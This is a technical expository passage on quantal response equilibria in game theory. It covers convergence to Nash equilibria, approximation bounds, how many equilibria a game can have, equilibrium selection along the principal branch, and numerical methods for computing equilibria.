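The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. The second is an equilibrium because a player who switches to A alone still gets 0. If the other player chooses A with probability p, A is better than B by p. In a logit QRE, p is always positive, so A is strictly better and each player chooses it more than half the time. A is then better by at least 1/2, so each player chooses B with probability at most exp(−λ/2). As λ grows, every logit QRE of this game converges to both playing A, and none comes near both playing B. The same is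 true for any response function that is monotone and approaches a best response as noise vanishes.

A Nash equilibrium can also fail to be a limit of logit equilibria because a player is indifferent between actions. If two of a player's actions always give the same payoff, a logit responder plays them with equal probability, so only Nash equilibria in which the player does the same can be limits.

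Both examples depend on exact ties. If both players in the first game get 0.01 instead of 0 when they both choose B, each strictly prefers B when the other is certain to play it. The equilibrium in which both play B is then a limit of logit QRE. But the game has no logit QRE in which both players mostly choose B until the precision λ reaches about 765. At λ = 1,000 it has one in which each player chooses A less than once in 20,000 games. So an equilibrium can be a limit of QRE even though no QRE is near it at the precisions people actually show. When several equilibria are limits, one can choose among them by following the principal branch from uniform play.

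### Harsanyi's vanishing shocks

In 1973 Harsanyi took a similar limit for a different purpose, to explain why indifferent players, such as Row in the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, would mix in exactly the right proportions. He supposed that the payoffs in the table leave out small influences that each player knows privately, and he modelled these as independent, continuously distributed shocks to the payoff from each combination of actions. A player then almost always has one best action and doesn't need to randomise, though the choice still looks random to the others. As the shocks shrink, the frequencies with which players choose each action approach those of the mixed equilibrium, a result economists call purification.

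The logit QRE at λ = 100 illustrates the idea, with a shock to each action instead of each combination of actions. Row plays Up unless the shock to Down exceeds the shock to Up by more than about 0.00016, which happens slightly less than half the time. Column plays Right unless the shock to Left exceeds the shock to Right by more than about 0.016, which happens about one time in six. Neither player deliberately randomizes, but the frequencies of their choices are very close to the Nash probabilities. Row's tiny advantage from Up and Column's from Right are enough to determine these frequencies, which indifference alone can't do.

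Harsanyi also proved a converse that the limit theorem for QRE lacks. Every regular equilibrium is the limit of equilibria with vanishing shocks, whichever sequence of shock distributions one chooses. An equilibrium is regular if the equations that define it have a nonzero Jacobian determinant there, so a small change in the equations moves the solution slightly without destroying it. The converse also holds for shocks to single actions, including the Gumbel shocks behind the logit response. In almost all finite games every equilibrium is regular, so every Nash equilibrium of such a game is the limit of some sequence of logit QRE. The equilibrium in which both players choose B in the game above is an exception because the game's zero payoffs are exact ties.

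Exact ties are common in games where players move in turn, since changing a plan at a point that play never reaches affects nobody's payoff. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, applied Harsanyi's treatment to such games, assuming that everyone sees all previous moves and the payoffs at the end are generic. They found that if no player moves more than once along any path, the only equilibrium that survives is the one given by backward induction, which starts with the best choice at the last move and works back to the first. If a player can move more than once, other equilibria can survive, but they all lead to the same outcome as backward induction.

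Harsanyi justified Nash equilibrium by adding random shocks to payoffs and letting them shrink to zero. QRE borrows the shocks, but they are "not removed in some limit", as Goeree and colleagues wrote in their 2005 paper. QRE treats the noise as part of behaviour, and researchers estimate its size from data.

### How close is a QRE to a Nash equilibrium?

The limit theorem gives no bound on how large λ has to be for a quantal response equilibrium to be close to a Nash equilibrium. One way to measure closeness is by how much a player could still gain by changing strategy alone. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε this way.

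A bound follows from the entropy form of the logit response, in which player i's strategy maximises expected payoff plus H/λ. Switching to a single action a would give entropy zero, so

uᵢ(a, σ) + 0 ≤ uᵢ(σ) + H(σᵢ)/λ.

The gain from switching is therefore at most H(σᵢ)/λ. With J actions, entropy is at most ln J, so a logit QRE is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

ε ≤ (ln J)/λ,

where J is the largest number of actions that any player has. For example, suppose that payoffs are in dollars, that each player has ten actions, and that λ = 100. Since ln 10 ≈ 2.30, nobody can gain more than 2.3 cents by switching. To guarantee at most one cent, λ has to be about 230. The number of players doesn't matter.

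The table compares the bound with the gains available in matching pennies.

| λ | QRE (q, p) | Row's possible gain | Column's possible gain | Bound, (ln 2)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.759, 0.262) | 0.276 | 0.271 | 0.693 |
| 2 | (0.675, 0.197) | 0.119 | 0.138 | 0.347 |
| 10 | (0.540, 0.168) | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.069 |
| 100 | (0.504, 0.167) | 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 0.0069 |

Researchers use this bound when searching for approximate Nash equilibria. The method in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) can miss equilibria in which some action has probability zero. Adding an entropy bonus to the payoffs gives every action positive probability and still limits how much any player could gain by deviating in the original game. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) takes the same approach and sets the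 temperature, 1/λ, low enough that the bound is below the desired ε.

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replaced the bound with an exact formula. Taking logarithms in the logit formula gives λu(a) = ln σᵢ(a) + c, where c is the same for all of the player's actions. Subtracting the average of this equation from its largest value gives

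largest gain = (H(σᵢ) + ln m)/λ,

where m is the probability of the player's most likely action. For Row in matching pennies at λ = 1, H ≈ 0.553 and ln 0.759 ≈ −0.276, which gives the gain of 0.276 in the table. If a player chooses uniformly in the QRE, H = ln J and ln m = −ln J, so the gain is zero. A QRE in which everyone chooses uniformly is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues use the formula to decide whose noise to reduce first when simulated players learn to play a game.

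The formula also shows how far the simple bound is from the worst case. For a given m, entropy is largest when the other J − 1 actions are equally likely, which happens when one action is better than all the rest by the same amount. Mistakes lose little payoff when that amount is small and are rare when it is large, so the expected gain from switching to the best action is largest at an intermediate amount. There, λ times the gain equals the number w that solves w·exp(w) = (J − 1)/e.

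| Number of actions, J | Simple bound on λ × gain (ln J) | Largest possible λ × gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.42 |

With two actions, the simple bound (log J)/λ is about two and a half times as large as the best possible bound, but this ratio falls toward 1 as the number of actions J grows. No bound of a smaller order than (log J)/λ can therefore hold for all games.

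Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) established the corresponding result for two-player zero-sum games in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*. If one player has M actions and the other has N, the worst-case error lies between two constant multiples of (log M + log N)/λ. The error here is the Nikaido–Isoda error, the sum of the amounts that the two players could gain by switching strategies, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (2020) shows that a Nikaido–Isoda error of at most ε implies an ε-Nash equilibrium, and that an ε-Nash equilibrium has a Nikaido–Isoda error of at most 2ε.

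Adding the two players' simple bounds gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from a zero-sum game in which Row's payoff is a number that depends only on Row's action, minus a number that depends only on Column's. Each player then faces a separate choice problem, so they can both be at the worst case in the table. With 1,000 actions each and λ = 100, the error can be as large as 0.088, while the upper bound is 0.138. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the general worst case to two independent single-player problems in the same way.

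The error can stay finite when players choose from a continuum, even though the logarithms grow without limit as the number of choices increases. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if payoffs are smooth and the equilibrium uses a few isolated, well-behaved points, the error is (d + d′)/(2λ) plus terms of order 1/λ², where d and d′ are the dimensions of the two players' choices. In each dimension, the payoff falls by about cx² at a small distance x from a best point. The logit response is then close to a normal distribution with variance 1/(2λc), so the average loss is c · 1/(2λc) = 1/(2λ) per dimension, whatever the value of c.

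These are worst cases over many games, and the error may fall much faster in a particular game. In the prisoner's dilemma from Andreoni and Miller's experiment, defecting always earns a player at least 4 more than cooperating. At λ = 2, each player cooperates about once in 3,000 games and could gain only 0.0013 by never cooperating, far below the simple bound of 0.35.

Strategies can be far from any Nash equilibrium even when no player could gain much by changing theirs. Suppose a player has two actions, and one always gives a payoff 0.001 higher than the other. In every Nash equilibrium, the player never chooses the worse action. At λ = 100, a logit responder still chooses it 47.5% of the time, and would gain less than 0.0005 by stopping.

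## How many quantal response equilibria can a game have?

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one QRE but doesn't rule out others. The number depends on the precision and on how each player's incentives change with the other players' behaviour.

### One equilibrium becomes three

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Let q be Row's chance of playing A and p Column's. Row expects p from A and 1 − p from B, so A is better by 2p − 1. Column faces the same problem, so the logit QRE are the solutions of

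q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1)))

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2q − 1))).

Every solution has q = p. At λ = 0 both are 1/2. At a higher λ, each player chooses A more often when the other does. If q were greater than p, Column would be facing the more frequent A, so Column would have to choose A more often than Row, which contradicts q > p. The same argument rules out p > q. Only one equation is left:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1))).

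Uniform play, p = 1/2, always solves the equation. Substituting m = 2p − 1 turns it into m = tanh(λm/2), whose other solutions are easier to find. The left-hand side is a line of slope 1, and the right-hand side is a curve that has slope λ/2 at m = 0 and flattens out on either side. If λ is at most 2, the curve meets the line only at zero. If λ is above 2, the curve starts out steeper than the line and then crosses it once on each side of zero, so there are three solutions in all. Wang (2026) uses the same equation as a test case in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*.

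| λ | Chance of A in each QRE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 0.315, 0.5, 0.685 |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.5, 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.007, 0.5, 0.993 |

At λ = 3, players in either outer equilibrium match about 87% of the time, compared with 50% in the middle one. The middle equilibrium is unstable. If each player expects the other to choose A with probability 0.51, both respond by choosing A with probability 0.515. The response to that is 0.522, and further responses climb to 0.93.

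Other response functions can give infinitely many equilibria. Under Rosenthal's linear response with a constant of 1/2, Row's chance of A is 1/2 + (2p − 1)/2 = p, so each player copies the other's probability, and every profile with q = p is a QRE. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, gives a similar example in which a line of equilibria appears at a single value of λ.

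### Low precision gives a unique equilibrium

When the precision λ is low, players hardly react to one another, and the joint response F is a contraction. F then has exactly one fixed point, and applying F repeatedly from any starting profile converges to it. McKelvey and Palfrey used a contraction argument for the logit case. The version here also gives an explicit bound on λ.

Let n be the number of players and R the largest payoff range of any player. Define the distance between two profiles as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of one player's actions. Suppose two profiles are a distance d apart.

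1. Going from one profile to the other moves at most a share d of each opponent's probability between actions. For one opponent, this changes the expected payoff of any action by at most Rd. With n − 1 opponents the change is at most (n − 1)Rd, so the gap between two actions' payoffs changes by at most 2(n − 1)Rd.

2. In a logit response, the odds of choosing from one set of actions rather than from the rest are a ratio of sums of exponentials. If no payoff gap changes by more than 2(n − 1)Rd, the logarithm of these odds changes by at most 2λ(n − 1)Rd.

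3. If the logarithm of the odds is z, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the slope of this function is never more than 1/4. The probability therefore changes by at most λ(n − 1)Rd/2.

So F is a contraction, and the QRE is unique, if

λ < 2 / ((n − 1)R).

In the coordination game, n = 2 and R = 1, so the bound is 2, which is exactly the value of λ at which the extra equilibria appear. So no higher bound that depends only on n and R can hold for all two-player games. For a particular game, though, the bound can be much lower than necessary. In matching pennies, Row's payoffs have a range of 10, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for λ < 0.2, although the game has a unique QRE at every λ.

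With more players, one can improve the bound by replacing R with the most that a single opponent can change a player's payoff while everyone else's action stays fixed. For instance, suppose three players each choose A or B and get 1 for every other player they match. Payoffs run from 0 to 2, so the original bound is 0.5. One opponent can change a player's payoff by at most 1, so the improved bound is 1. The symmetric equilibria satisfy m = tanh(λm), which has extra solutions as soon as λ exceeds 1.

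Wang derives a different condition, using Euclidean distance, for games in which each player's payoffs are linear in the others' strategies, as they always are with two players. A logit response moves at most λ/2 times as far as the payoffs do, so F is a contraction if the payoffs move less than 2/λ times as far as the strategies. Earlier versions of this argument used λ instead of λ/2, so they guaranteed uniqueness in the coordination game only up to λ = 1, while Wang's version guarantees it up to λ = 2. Wang's condition also has an advantage when players influence one another in opposite directions. In Wang's example with m groups of players, bounds that add up the sizes of all the influences, like the one derived above, are too strict by a factor of about √m.

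These arguments work only if the response isn't infinitely steep. Zhang proves uniqueness at low λ for every response with a bounded slope near equal payoffs, and uses the same coordination game to show why the condition matters. Suppose a player chooses the better action with probability 1/2 + √(λΔ)/2, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is that action's payoff advantage. This curve is continuous but vertical at Δ = 0. For 0 < λ ≤ 1, the game has three QRE, at (1 − λ)/2, 1/2 and (1 + λ)/2. At λ = 0.01 they are 0.495, 0.5 and 0.505, so the game has three equilibria even when players are almost completely insensitive to payoffs.

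### Zero-sum games have one equilibrium at every precision

In a two-player zero-sum game, the logit QRE is unique however large λ is, as long as it is finite. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

D(x‖x′) = Σ x(a) ln(x(a)/x′(a)).

It is never negative, and it is zero only if x and x′ are the same. It is finite here because a logit QRE gives every action positive probability.

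Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both QRE, where x and x′ are Row's strategies and y and y′ are Column's. Let u be Row's expected payoff, so that Column's is −u. Taking logarithms of Row's logit formula in both equilibria and subtracting gives

ln x(a) − ln x′(a) = λ[u(a, y) − u(a, y′)] + c,

where c is the same for all of Row's actions. Multiply by x(a) − x′(a) and add up over a. The constant disappears because x and x′ both sum to 1, and the left-hand side becomes a sum of two divergences:

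D(x‖x′) + D(x′‖x) = λ[u(x, y) − u(x, y′) − u(x′, y) + u(x′, y′)].

The same steps for Column give

D(y‖y′) + D(y′‖y) = −λ[u(x, y) − u(x, y′) − u(x′, y) + u(x′, y′)].

The right-hand sides cancel, so the four divergences add up to zero. None of them is negative, so each is zero. Therefore x = x′ and y = y′.

A zero-sum game can have more than one Nash equilibrium. If every payoff is 0, for example, every strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium, but the only logit QRE is uniform play.

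Ma gives this proof for networks, in which each player chooses one action and uses it in a separate two-player game with every neighbour. The payoffs of all players must add up to zero for every combination of actions, but the individual two-player games need not be zero-sum. If we fix everyone else's actions, the total can stay at zero only if two neighbours' combined payoff from their game is a function of one neighbour's action plus a function of the other's. These functions drop out of the calculation just as the constant c does, so the terms still cancel.

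The proof works whenever the right-hand sides add up to zero or less. In the coordination game their sum can be positive, because when both players move toward A, A becomes better for both. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a condition that rules this out for any number of players. They put the costs that players impose on one another in a matrix C and require C plus its transpose to be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀ(C + Cᵀ)v is never negative for any vector v. For an ordinary finite game where players interact in pairs, the condition adds nothing to the zero-sum case, since it forces each pair's costs to cancel. But Yu and colleagues also let a player's costs depend on that player's own strategy, as they might if the player were a population of drivers crowding a road. Enough crowding can make the equilibrium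 unique even when the costs between players don't cancel.

### Slopes in matching pennies

Matching pennies isn't zero-sum, but it also has a unique QRE at every λ. As in the earlier calculation for λ = 1, Row's response rises with p and Column's falls with q, so the two curves can cross only once.

This uniqueness holds for every regular response function, not just logit, because the argument uses only continuity and responsiveness. A different noise distribution would move the equilibrium but not add another. In the coordination game, both response curves rise, so they can cross more than once.

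### Branches of equilibria

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, for almost all games, the path of equilibria that starts from uniform play at λ = 0 leads to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows without limit. This path is called the principal branch. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, extends the result to other smooth, monotone responses that approach a best response as noise vanishes.

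The proof shows that in almost all games the pairs of a precision λ and a QRE at that λ form smooth curves that never cross or fork and can end only at λ = 0. The principal branch starts at λ = 0, where uniform play is the only equilibrium, so no other curve can reach λ = 0. Every other curve therefore either closes into a loop or goes to infinite λ at both ends.

The number of QRE is therefore almost always odd. If no curve turns back at a given value of λ, the principal branch passes through that value an odd number of times, because it starts below the value and ends above it. Every other curve passes through it an even number of times. New equilibria therefore appear in pairs as λ rises, at a point where a curve turns back. Friedman and Mauersberger note that the number at any given λ is finite.

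A similar rule holds for Nash equilibria. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, explain that a two-player game without certain coincidences in its payoffs has an odd number of Nash equilibria. In the argument, paths join the equilibria in pairs, except for one equilibrium, which is joined to an artificial point that isn't an equilibrium. This resembles the walk through the rooms in the proof of Sperner's lemma.

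The coordination game at the start of this section is one of the exceptions, because its two actions are exactly equivalent. Its principal branch forks at λ = 2, and the paths from there lead to the three Nash equilibria. A small difference between the actions removes the fork. If the payoff for matching on A is 1.1 instead of 1, the principal branch bends toward A, and the probability of A reaches 0.95 at λ = 3. The other two quantal response equilibria lie on a separate curve, which starts at λ ≈ 2.29.

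Extra equilibria can also disappear again as precision rises. Harris, McCallum and Harré (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, found games with a single Nash equilibrium, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, that have several logit QRE at intermediate precision. For example, suppose two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 22 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is always better, by 1 against a defector and by 20 against a cooperator. At λ = 1 the game has three QRE. In one, each player cooperates about 8% of the time. In the other two, one player cooperates 26% of the time and the other 0.3%.

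The unequal equilibria exist because cooperating with someone who almost always defects lowers a player's payoff only slightly, so a noisy player does it fairly often. This makes defecting very profitable for the other player, who therefore hardly ever cooperates. These equilibria exist only for λ between about 0.37 and 2.98. Above that range, even the loss of 1 is enough to prevent frequent cooperation, and only the symmetric equilibrium remains. Harris and colleagues call this shape a "pleated loop". They prove that in two-player games with two actions each, equilibria can appear or vanish only at a fold, where two equilibria merge, or a cusp, where three do.

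### Which Nash equilibrium does the principal branch reach?

The principal branch usually leads to one Nash equilibrium, so it can be used to choose among several. In a stag hunt, which is a simple test of this method, two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who is the only one to choose stag gets 0.

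If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, stag pays 4p and hare pays 3. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4. The logit QRE are again symmetric, and they solve

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4p − 3))).

| λ | Chance of stag on the principal branch | Chance of stag in other QRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | none |
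| 1 | 0.06 | none |
| 2 | 0.003 | none |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.867 and 0.972 |
| 10 | less than 0.000001 | 0.782 and 0.99995 |

The principal branch leads to both hunters choosing hare, although both would be better off if they both hunted stag. When p = 1/2, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare 3, so any monotone response gives stag a probability below 1/2. The branch therefore stays below 1/2 for all positive λ, and the only Nash equilibrium with p ≤ 1/2 has both hunting hare. The other two QRE appear at λ ≈ 3.59, where p is about 0.92. As λ increases further, p rises toward 1 in one of them and falls toward 3/4 in the other.

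Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. In a coordination game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. A hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium loses 1, and one who deviates from the hare equilibrium loses 3, so the products are 1 and 9. Harsanyi and Selten introduced this criterion in 1988 as part of their theory of how to select an equilibrium.

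Turocy (2005) stated in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in all 2×2 games, for any response with a monotonicity property. This holds for symmetric coordination games, by the argument just given. But Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) showed in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* that it can fail when the players' payoffs differ. According to Zhang's thesis, Turocy's proof assumed that one equilibrium action is better for both players against a random opponent. The branch does select that equilibrium when this condition holds, but an equilibrium can be risk-dominant without meeting it.

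A counterexample is a game in which Row gets 16 and Column gets 1 if both choose A, each gets 5 if both choose B, and both get nothing otherwise. The product of the two players' payoffs is 16 for A and 25 for B, so B is risk-dominant, but the principal branch leads to A. Against uniform play, Row prefers A by 5.5 and Column prefers B by only 2, so Row reacts more strongly at the same λ. At λ = 0.2, Row plays A 72% of the time and Column plays it 47%. As Row's probability of playing A rises, A becomes the better action for Column too, and by λ = 1 Column chooses it 73% of the time.

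Zhang and Hofbauer also found that when the penalty for precision is −Σ ln p(a), the branch selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of the *square roots* of the players' losses from deviating. In the example, the sums are 4 + 1 = 5 for A and 2√5 ≈ 4.47 for B, so it selects A. Zhang's calculations suggest that this rule is a good approximation for logit, probit and several other responses. Friedman and Mauersberger use axioms instead of a particular formula for the noise, and reach essentially the same conclusions about selection.

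The square roots make the outcome depend on the units of one player's payoffs. If we multiply all of Column's payoffs in the example by 16, the Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant equilibrium stay the same, but the principal branch now leads to B. Using a common λ therefore means assuming that payoffs are comparable between players. This may be reasonable when everyone is earning money in the same experiment, but it is less reasonable when payoffs represent satisfaction.

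### Is the selected equilibrium a prediction?

One argument for reading the branch as a prediction is that people learn. Beginners choose almost at random, and as they gain experience they estimate payoffs more precisely, so λ rises and play moves along the branch. Zhang reports that estimates of λ usually increase during an experiment. But play follows the branch only if it also stays near equilibrium at every stage, and players may not start from uniform play. Two hunters with λ = 4 who arrive expecting each other to hunt stag can remain in the equilibrium where each hunts stag 97% of the time.

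*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes one way learning can stall. In its model, players respond repeatedly to one another's behaviour while their precision λ gradually rises from zero. At low λ these responses settle at the QRE, but at higher λ they may become unstable, as happens in matching pennies at λ ≈ 0.75. The QRE branch continues smoothly to the Nash equilibrium, but players who adjust this way would stop settling on the branch long before they reached that equilibrium.

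Play may also have to jump, because on some principal branches λ falls before rising again, and players whose precision only increases can't follow every part of the path. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) studies such jumps, which occur where the number of equilibria changes between one and three. The stag hunt has one off its principal branch. If hunters who cooperate at λ = 4 become less precise and λ drops below 3.59, their equilibrium disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, each hunts stag less than once in 40,000 games. Raising λ back to 4 restores the cooperative equilibrium, but the hunters have no reason to return to it.

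The selection also depends on actions that no rational player would use. Zhang gives the example of a symmetric game with these payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Without action 3, action 1 pays 3.5 against uniform play and action 2 pays 2.5, so the branch leads to both players choosing 1. Action 3 is worse than action 2 whatever the opponent does, so it can't be part of any Nash equilibrium. But when it is available, a player who chooses at random picks it a third of the time. Action 2 does very well against it and now averages 4, compared with 2.33 for action 1. The branch then leads to both players choosing 2. Zhang proves that in any two-player symmetric game, one can make the branch select any strict symmetric Nash equilibrium by adding a single dominated action. (An equilibrium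 is strict if every deviation makes the deviating player worse off.)

Hilbe (2010), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, describes a related effect in a coordination game with a safe outside option. The option is never part of an equilibrium, but listing it twice changes the path of the branch. This is a defect in a theory of rational choice, but it may be an advantage in describing people, since Hilbe discusses an experiment in which the logit equilibrium correctly predicts such an effect and Nash equilibrium doesn't. Zhang also cites experiments by Cooper and colleagues in which dominated actions influenced which equilibrium the players reached.

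With three or more actions, it can be hard to guess where the branch will end. In another of Zhang's examples, action 1 earns 6, 0 and 2 against actions 1, 2 and 3, action 2 earns 0, 5 and 3, and action 3 earns 2, 3 and 4. Action 1 is the best response to anyone who plays it at least half the time, a property commonly used to generalise risk dominance. Action 3 is the best response to uniform play. But when Zhang followed the logit branch numerically, it ended with both players choosing action 2.

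Most players may not choose an equilibrium even when theory clearly favours it. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment with a 2×2 coordination game in which one equilibrium was both risk-dominant and better for the players, yet only half of the subjects chose its action.

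## Can the equilibrium be computed?

The obvious way to find a QRE is to start from any strategy profile and repeatedly apply the players' quantal responses. This always converges at low precision because the joint response is a contraction, but at higher precision it can fail to converge even in a game with only one QRE.

### Repeating the response

In matching pennies, let g again be the map that takes Row's chance of Up, finds Column's response to it, and returns Row's response to that. By the chain rule, the slope of g at the QRE is

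−48λ² · q(1 − q) · p(1 − p).

At λ = 0.5 the QRE is about (0.770, 0.368) and the slope is −0.49, so each round roughly halves the error and reverses its sign. At λ = 1 the slope is −1.70, so each round makes a small error 70% larger. The table shows Row's chance of Up over successive rounds, starting from 0.75. In the last column, each new value is the average of the old value and the response to it.

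| Round | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.733 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 0.769 | 0.685 | 0.759 |
| 9 | 0.770 | 0.994 | 0.759 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.368 | 0.759 |

Without averaging, the values at λ = 1 end up cycling between about 0.37 and 0.996, although they started within 0.01 of the QRE. Averaging works because the response overshoots. If the new value puts weight w on the response and 1 − w on the old value, the slope changes from −1.70 to 1 − w − 1.70w. For w = 1/2 this is −0.35, so the error shrinks by about two thirds in each round.

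The weight has to fall as the precision rises. At λ = 10 the slope of g is about −167, and averaging converges only if w is below 0.012. If both players adjust at the same time, averaging takes about 770 rounds to gain each additional decimal digit of accuracy, even with the best weight.

Averaging can't bring a slope above 1 down below 1. In the coordination game where players get 1 for matching, the response has a slope of λ/2 at uniform play. At λ = 3 that slope is 1.5, and averaging with weight w on the response changes it to 1 + w/2, which is still above 1. The method then finds one of the two outer equilibria and never the middle one.

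Iteration can also fail to find any equilibrium. In a game that Lloyd Shapley described in 1964, each player has three actions arranged in a circle. Row gets 1 for matching Column, Column gets 1 for being one step ahead of Row, and all other payoffs are 0. Uniform play is a QRE at every λ. Near this QRE, the joint response multiplies some small departures by λ/3 and rotates them by 60 degrees, so their component in the original direction is λ/6 times their original size. Once λ exceeds 6, these departures grow for every weight w, and play spirals away from the QRE.

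### Following the branch

A more reliable method starts at λ = 0, where uniform play is the only QRE, and follows the principal branch from there. Turocy worked it out for logit QRE in his 2005 paper, using standard numerical techniques for tracing curves. For matching pennies, it helps to write the equilibrium conditions in terms of log-odds:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = λ(12p − 2)

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(2 − 4q).

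The method alternates between two steps.

1. Predict. Differentiating the equations gives the direction of the branch. At λ = 0 and q = p = 1/2, the log-odds of Up rise at a rate of 4 per unit of λ, and those of Left don't change. Moving to λ = 0.2 therefore gives log-odds of 0.8 and 0, or q = 0.690 and p = 0.500.

2. Correct. The branch is curved, so the prediction misses it slightly. Newton's method replaces the equations with their straight-line approximations at the predicted point and solves those. This gives q = 0.672 and p = 0.466, which is already within 0.0001 of the exact QRE.

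The next prediction starts from the corrected point. For λ = 0.4 it gives (0.785, 0.407), and the correction moves this to the QRE at (0.754, 0.400). Newton's method doesn't need the response to be a contraction, so it also works at λ = 1, where repeated response cycles.

Raising λ step by step fails where a branch bends back. The stag hunt has such a bend on its separate curve of equilibria. Solving its equilibrium condition for λ gives λ = ln(p/(1 − p))/(4p − 3), which is about 3.95 at p = 0.97, 3.59 at p = 0.92 and 3.96 at p = 0.87. As p decreases from 0.97 along this curve, λ falls to about 3.59 and then rises again. Below that value of λ, there is no nearby equilibrium.

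The remedy is to treat λ as one more unknown. If the players have k actions in total, the equilibrium conditions are k equations in k + 1 unknowns, whose solutions normally form a curve. The program moves a short distance along the curve's tangent, whether λ is rising or falling, and then makes a correction to return to the curve. At each step it picks the direction that continues its previous movement, so it goes around the bend instead of turning back. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter with code for the method, recommends using the logarithms of the probabilities as unknowns, because otherwise a step can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

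The free software package Gambit uses this method. It lengthens its steps when Newton's method converges quickly and shortens them when it doesn't, by at most 10% at a time. By default, it stops when no player could gain more than one hundred-millionth of the game's payoff range by deviating. On a small game of Selten's, λ rises by about 0.02 in the first step and by a tenth of its value in each of the last few, and the calculation ends at λ ≈ 1,077,000.

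Such calculations can solve games that other methods can't. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compares Gambit's logit method with a new exact algorithm on a three-player game. The logit method took 17 times as long as the exact algorithm on a reduced version of the game, but it solved the full version in 2 minutes and 34 seconds, which the exact algorithm couldn't do.

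Path-following from uniform play finds only the equilibria on the principal branch. To find others, one can start near a Nash equilibrium at a very high λ and trace back, but this requires finding that Nash equilibrium first. The method can also miss a fork when the game is exactly symmetric. In the coordination game, the branch forks at λ = 2, but uniform play satisfies the equations both below and above that value, so a program that starts at uniform play follows it to the mixed equilibrium.

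### Paths to a refined equilibrium

The Nash equilibrium at the end of the branch may include an action that a careful player would avoid. Suppose Column chooses between X and Y, and X always pays Column 1 less than Y. Row chooses between A and B, and gets 1 for choosing A when Column chooses X, and 0 otherwise. A is never worse than B and is sometimes better, so a careful player would choose A. But at λ = 10, Column chooses X less than once in 20,000 games, so A's advantage is tiny and Row chooses it only 50.01% of the time. As λ grows, the probability that Column chooses X shrinks faster than Row's sensitivity to payoffs increases, so Row's probability of choosing A tends to 1/2.

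Selten's concept of a normal-form perfect equilibrium excludes this outcome. It requires each strategy to remain optimal against some sequence of small trembles that give every action positive probability, and B is not optimal against any such sequence. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) computes a variant of logit QRE whose limits are always perfect in this sense. In this variant, players respond to slightly trembled versions of one another's strategies. The trembles are proportional to 1/(1 + ln(1 + λ)), so they shrink far more slowly than λ grows.

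In the example, suppose the tremble starts at 1% and falls equally on X and Y. At λ = 10,000, it still adds about 0.0005 to the probability of X that Row responds to. Multiplied by λ, this changes Row's log-odds by 4.9, so Row chooses A 99% of the time. For games with several stages, Hou and colleagues also avoid listing every complete plan of action, because the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

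### PPAD and FIXP

None of these methods is guaranteed to finish quickly on every game. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the input. The usual evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm is a proof that it is NP-complete. Roughgarden (2017) explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* why this kind of evidence doesn't suit equilibrium problems. An equilibrium always exists and is easy to check once found, so under standard assumptions finding one is easier than solving an NP-complete problem.

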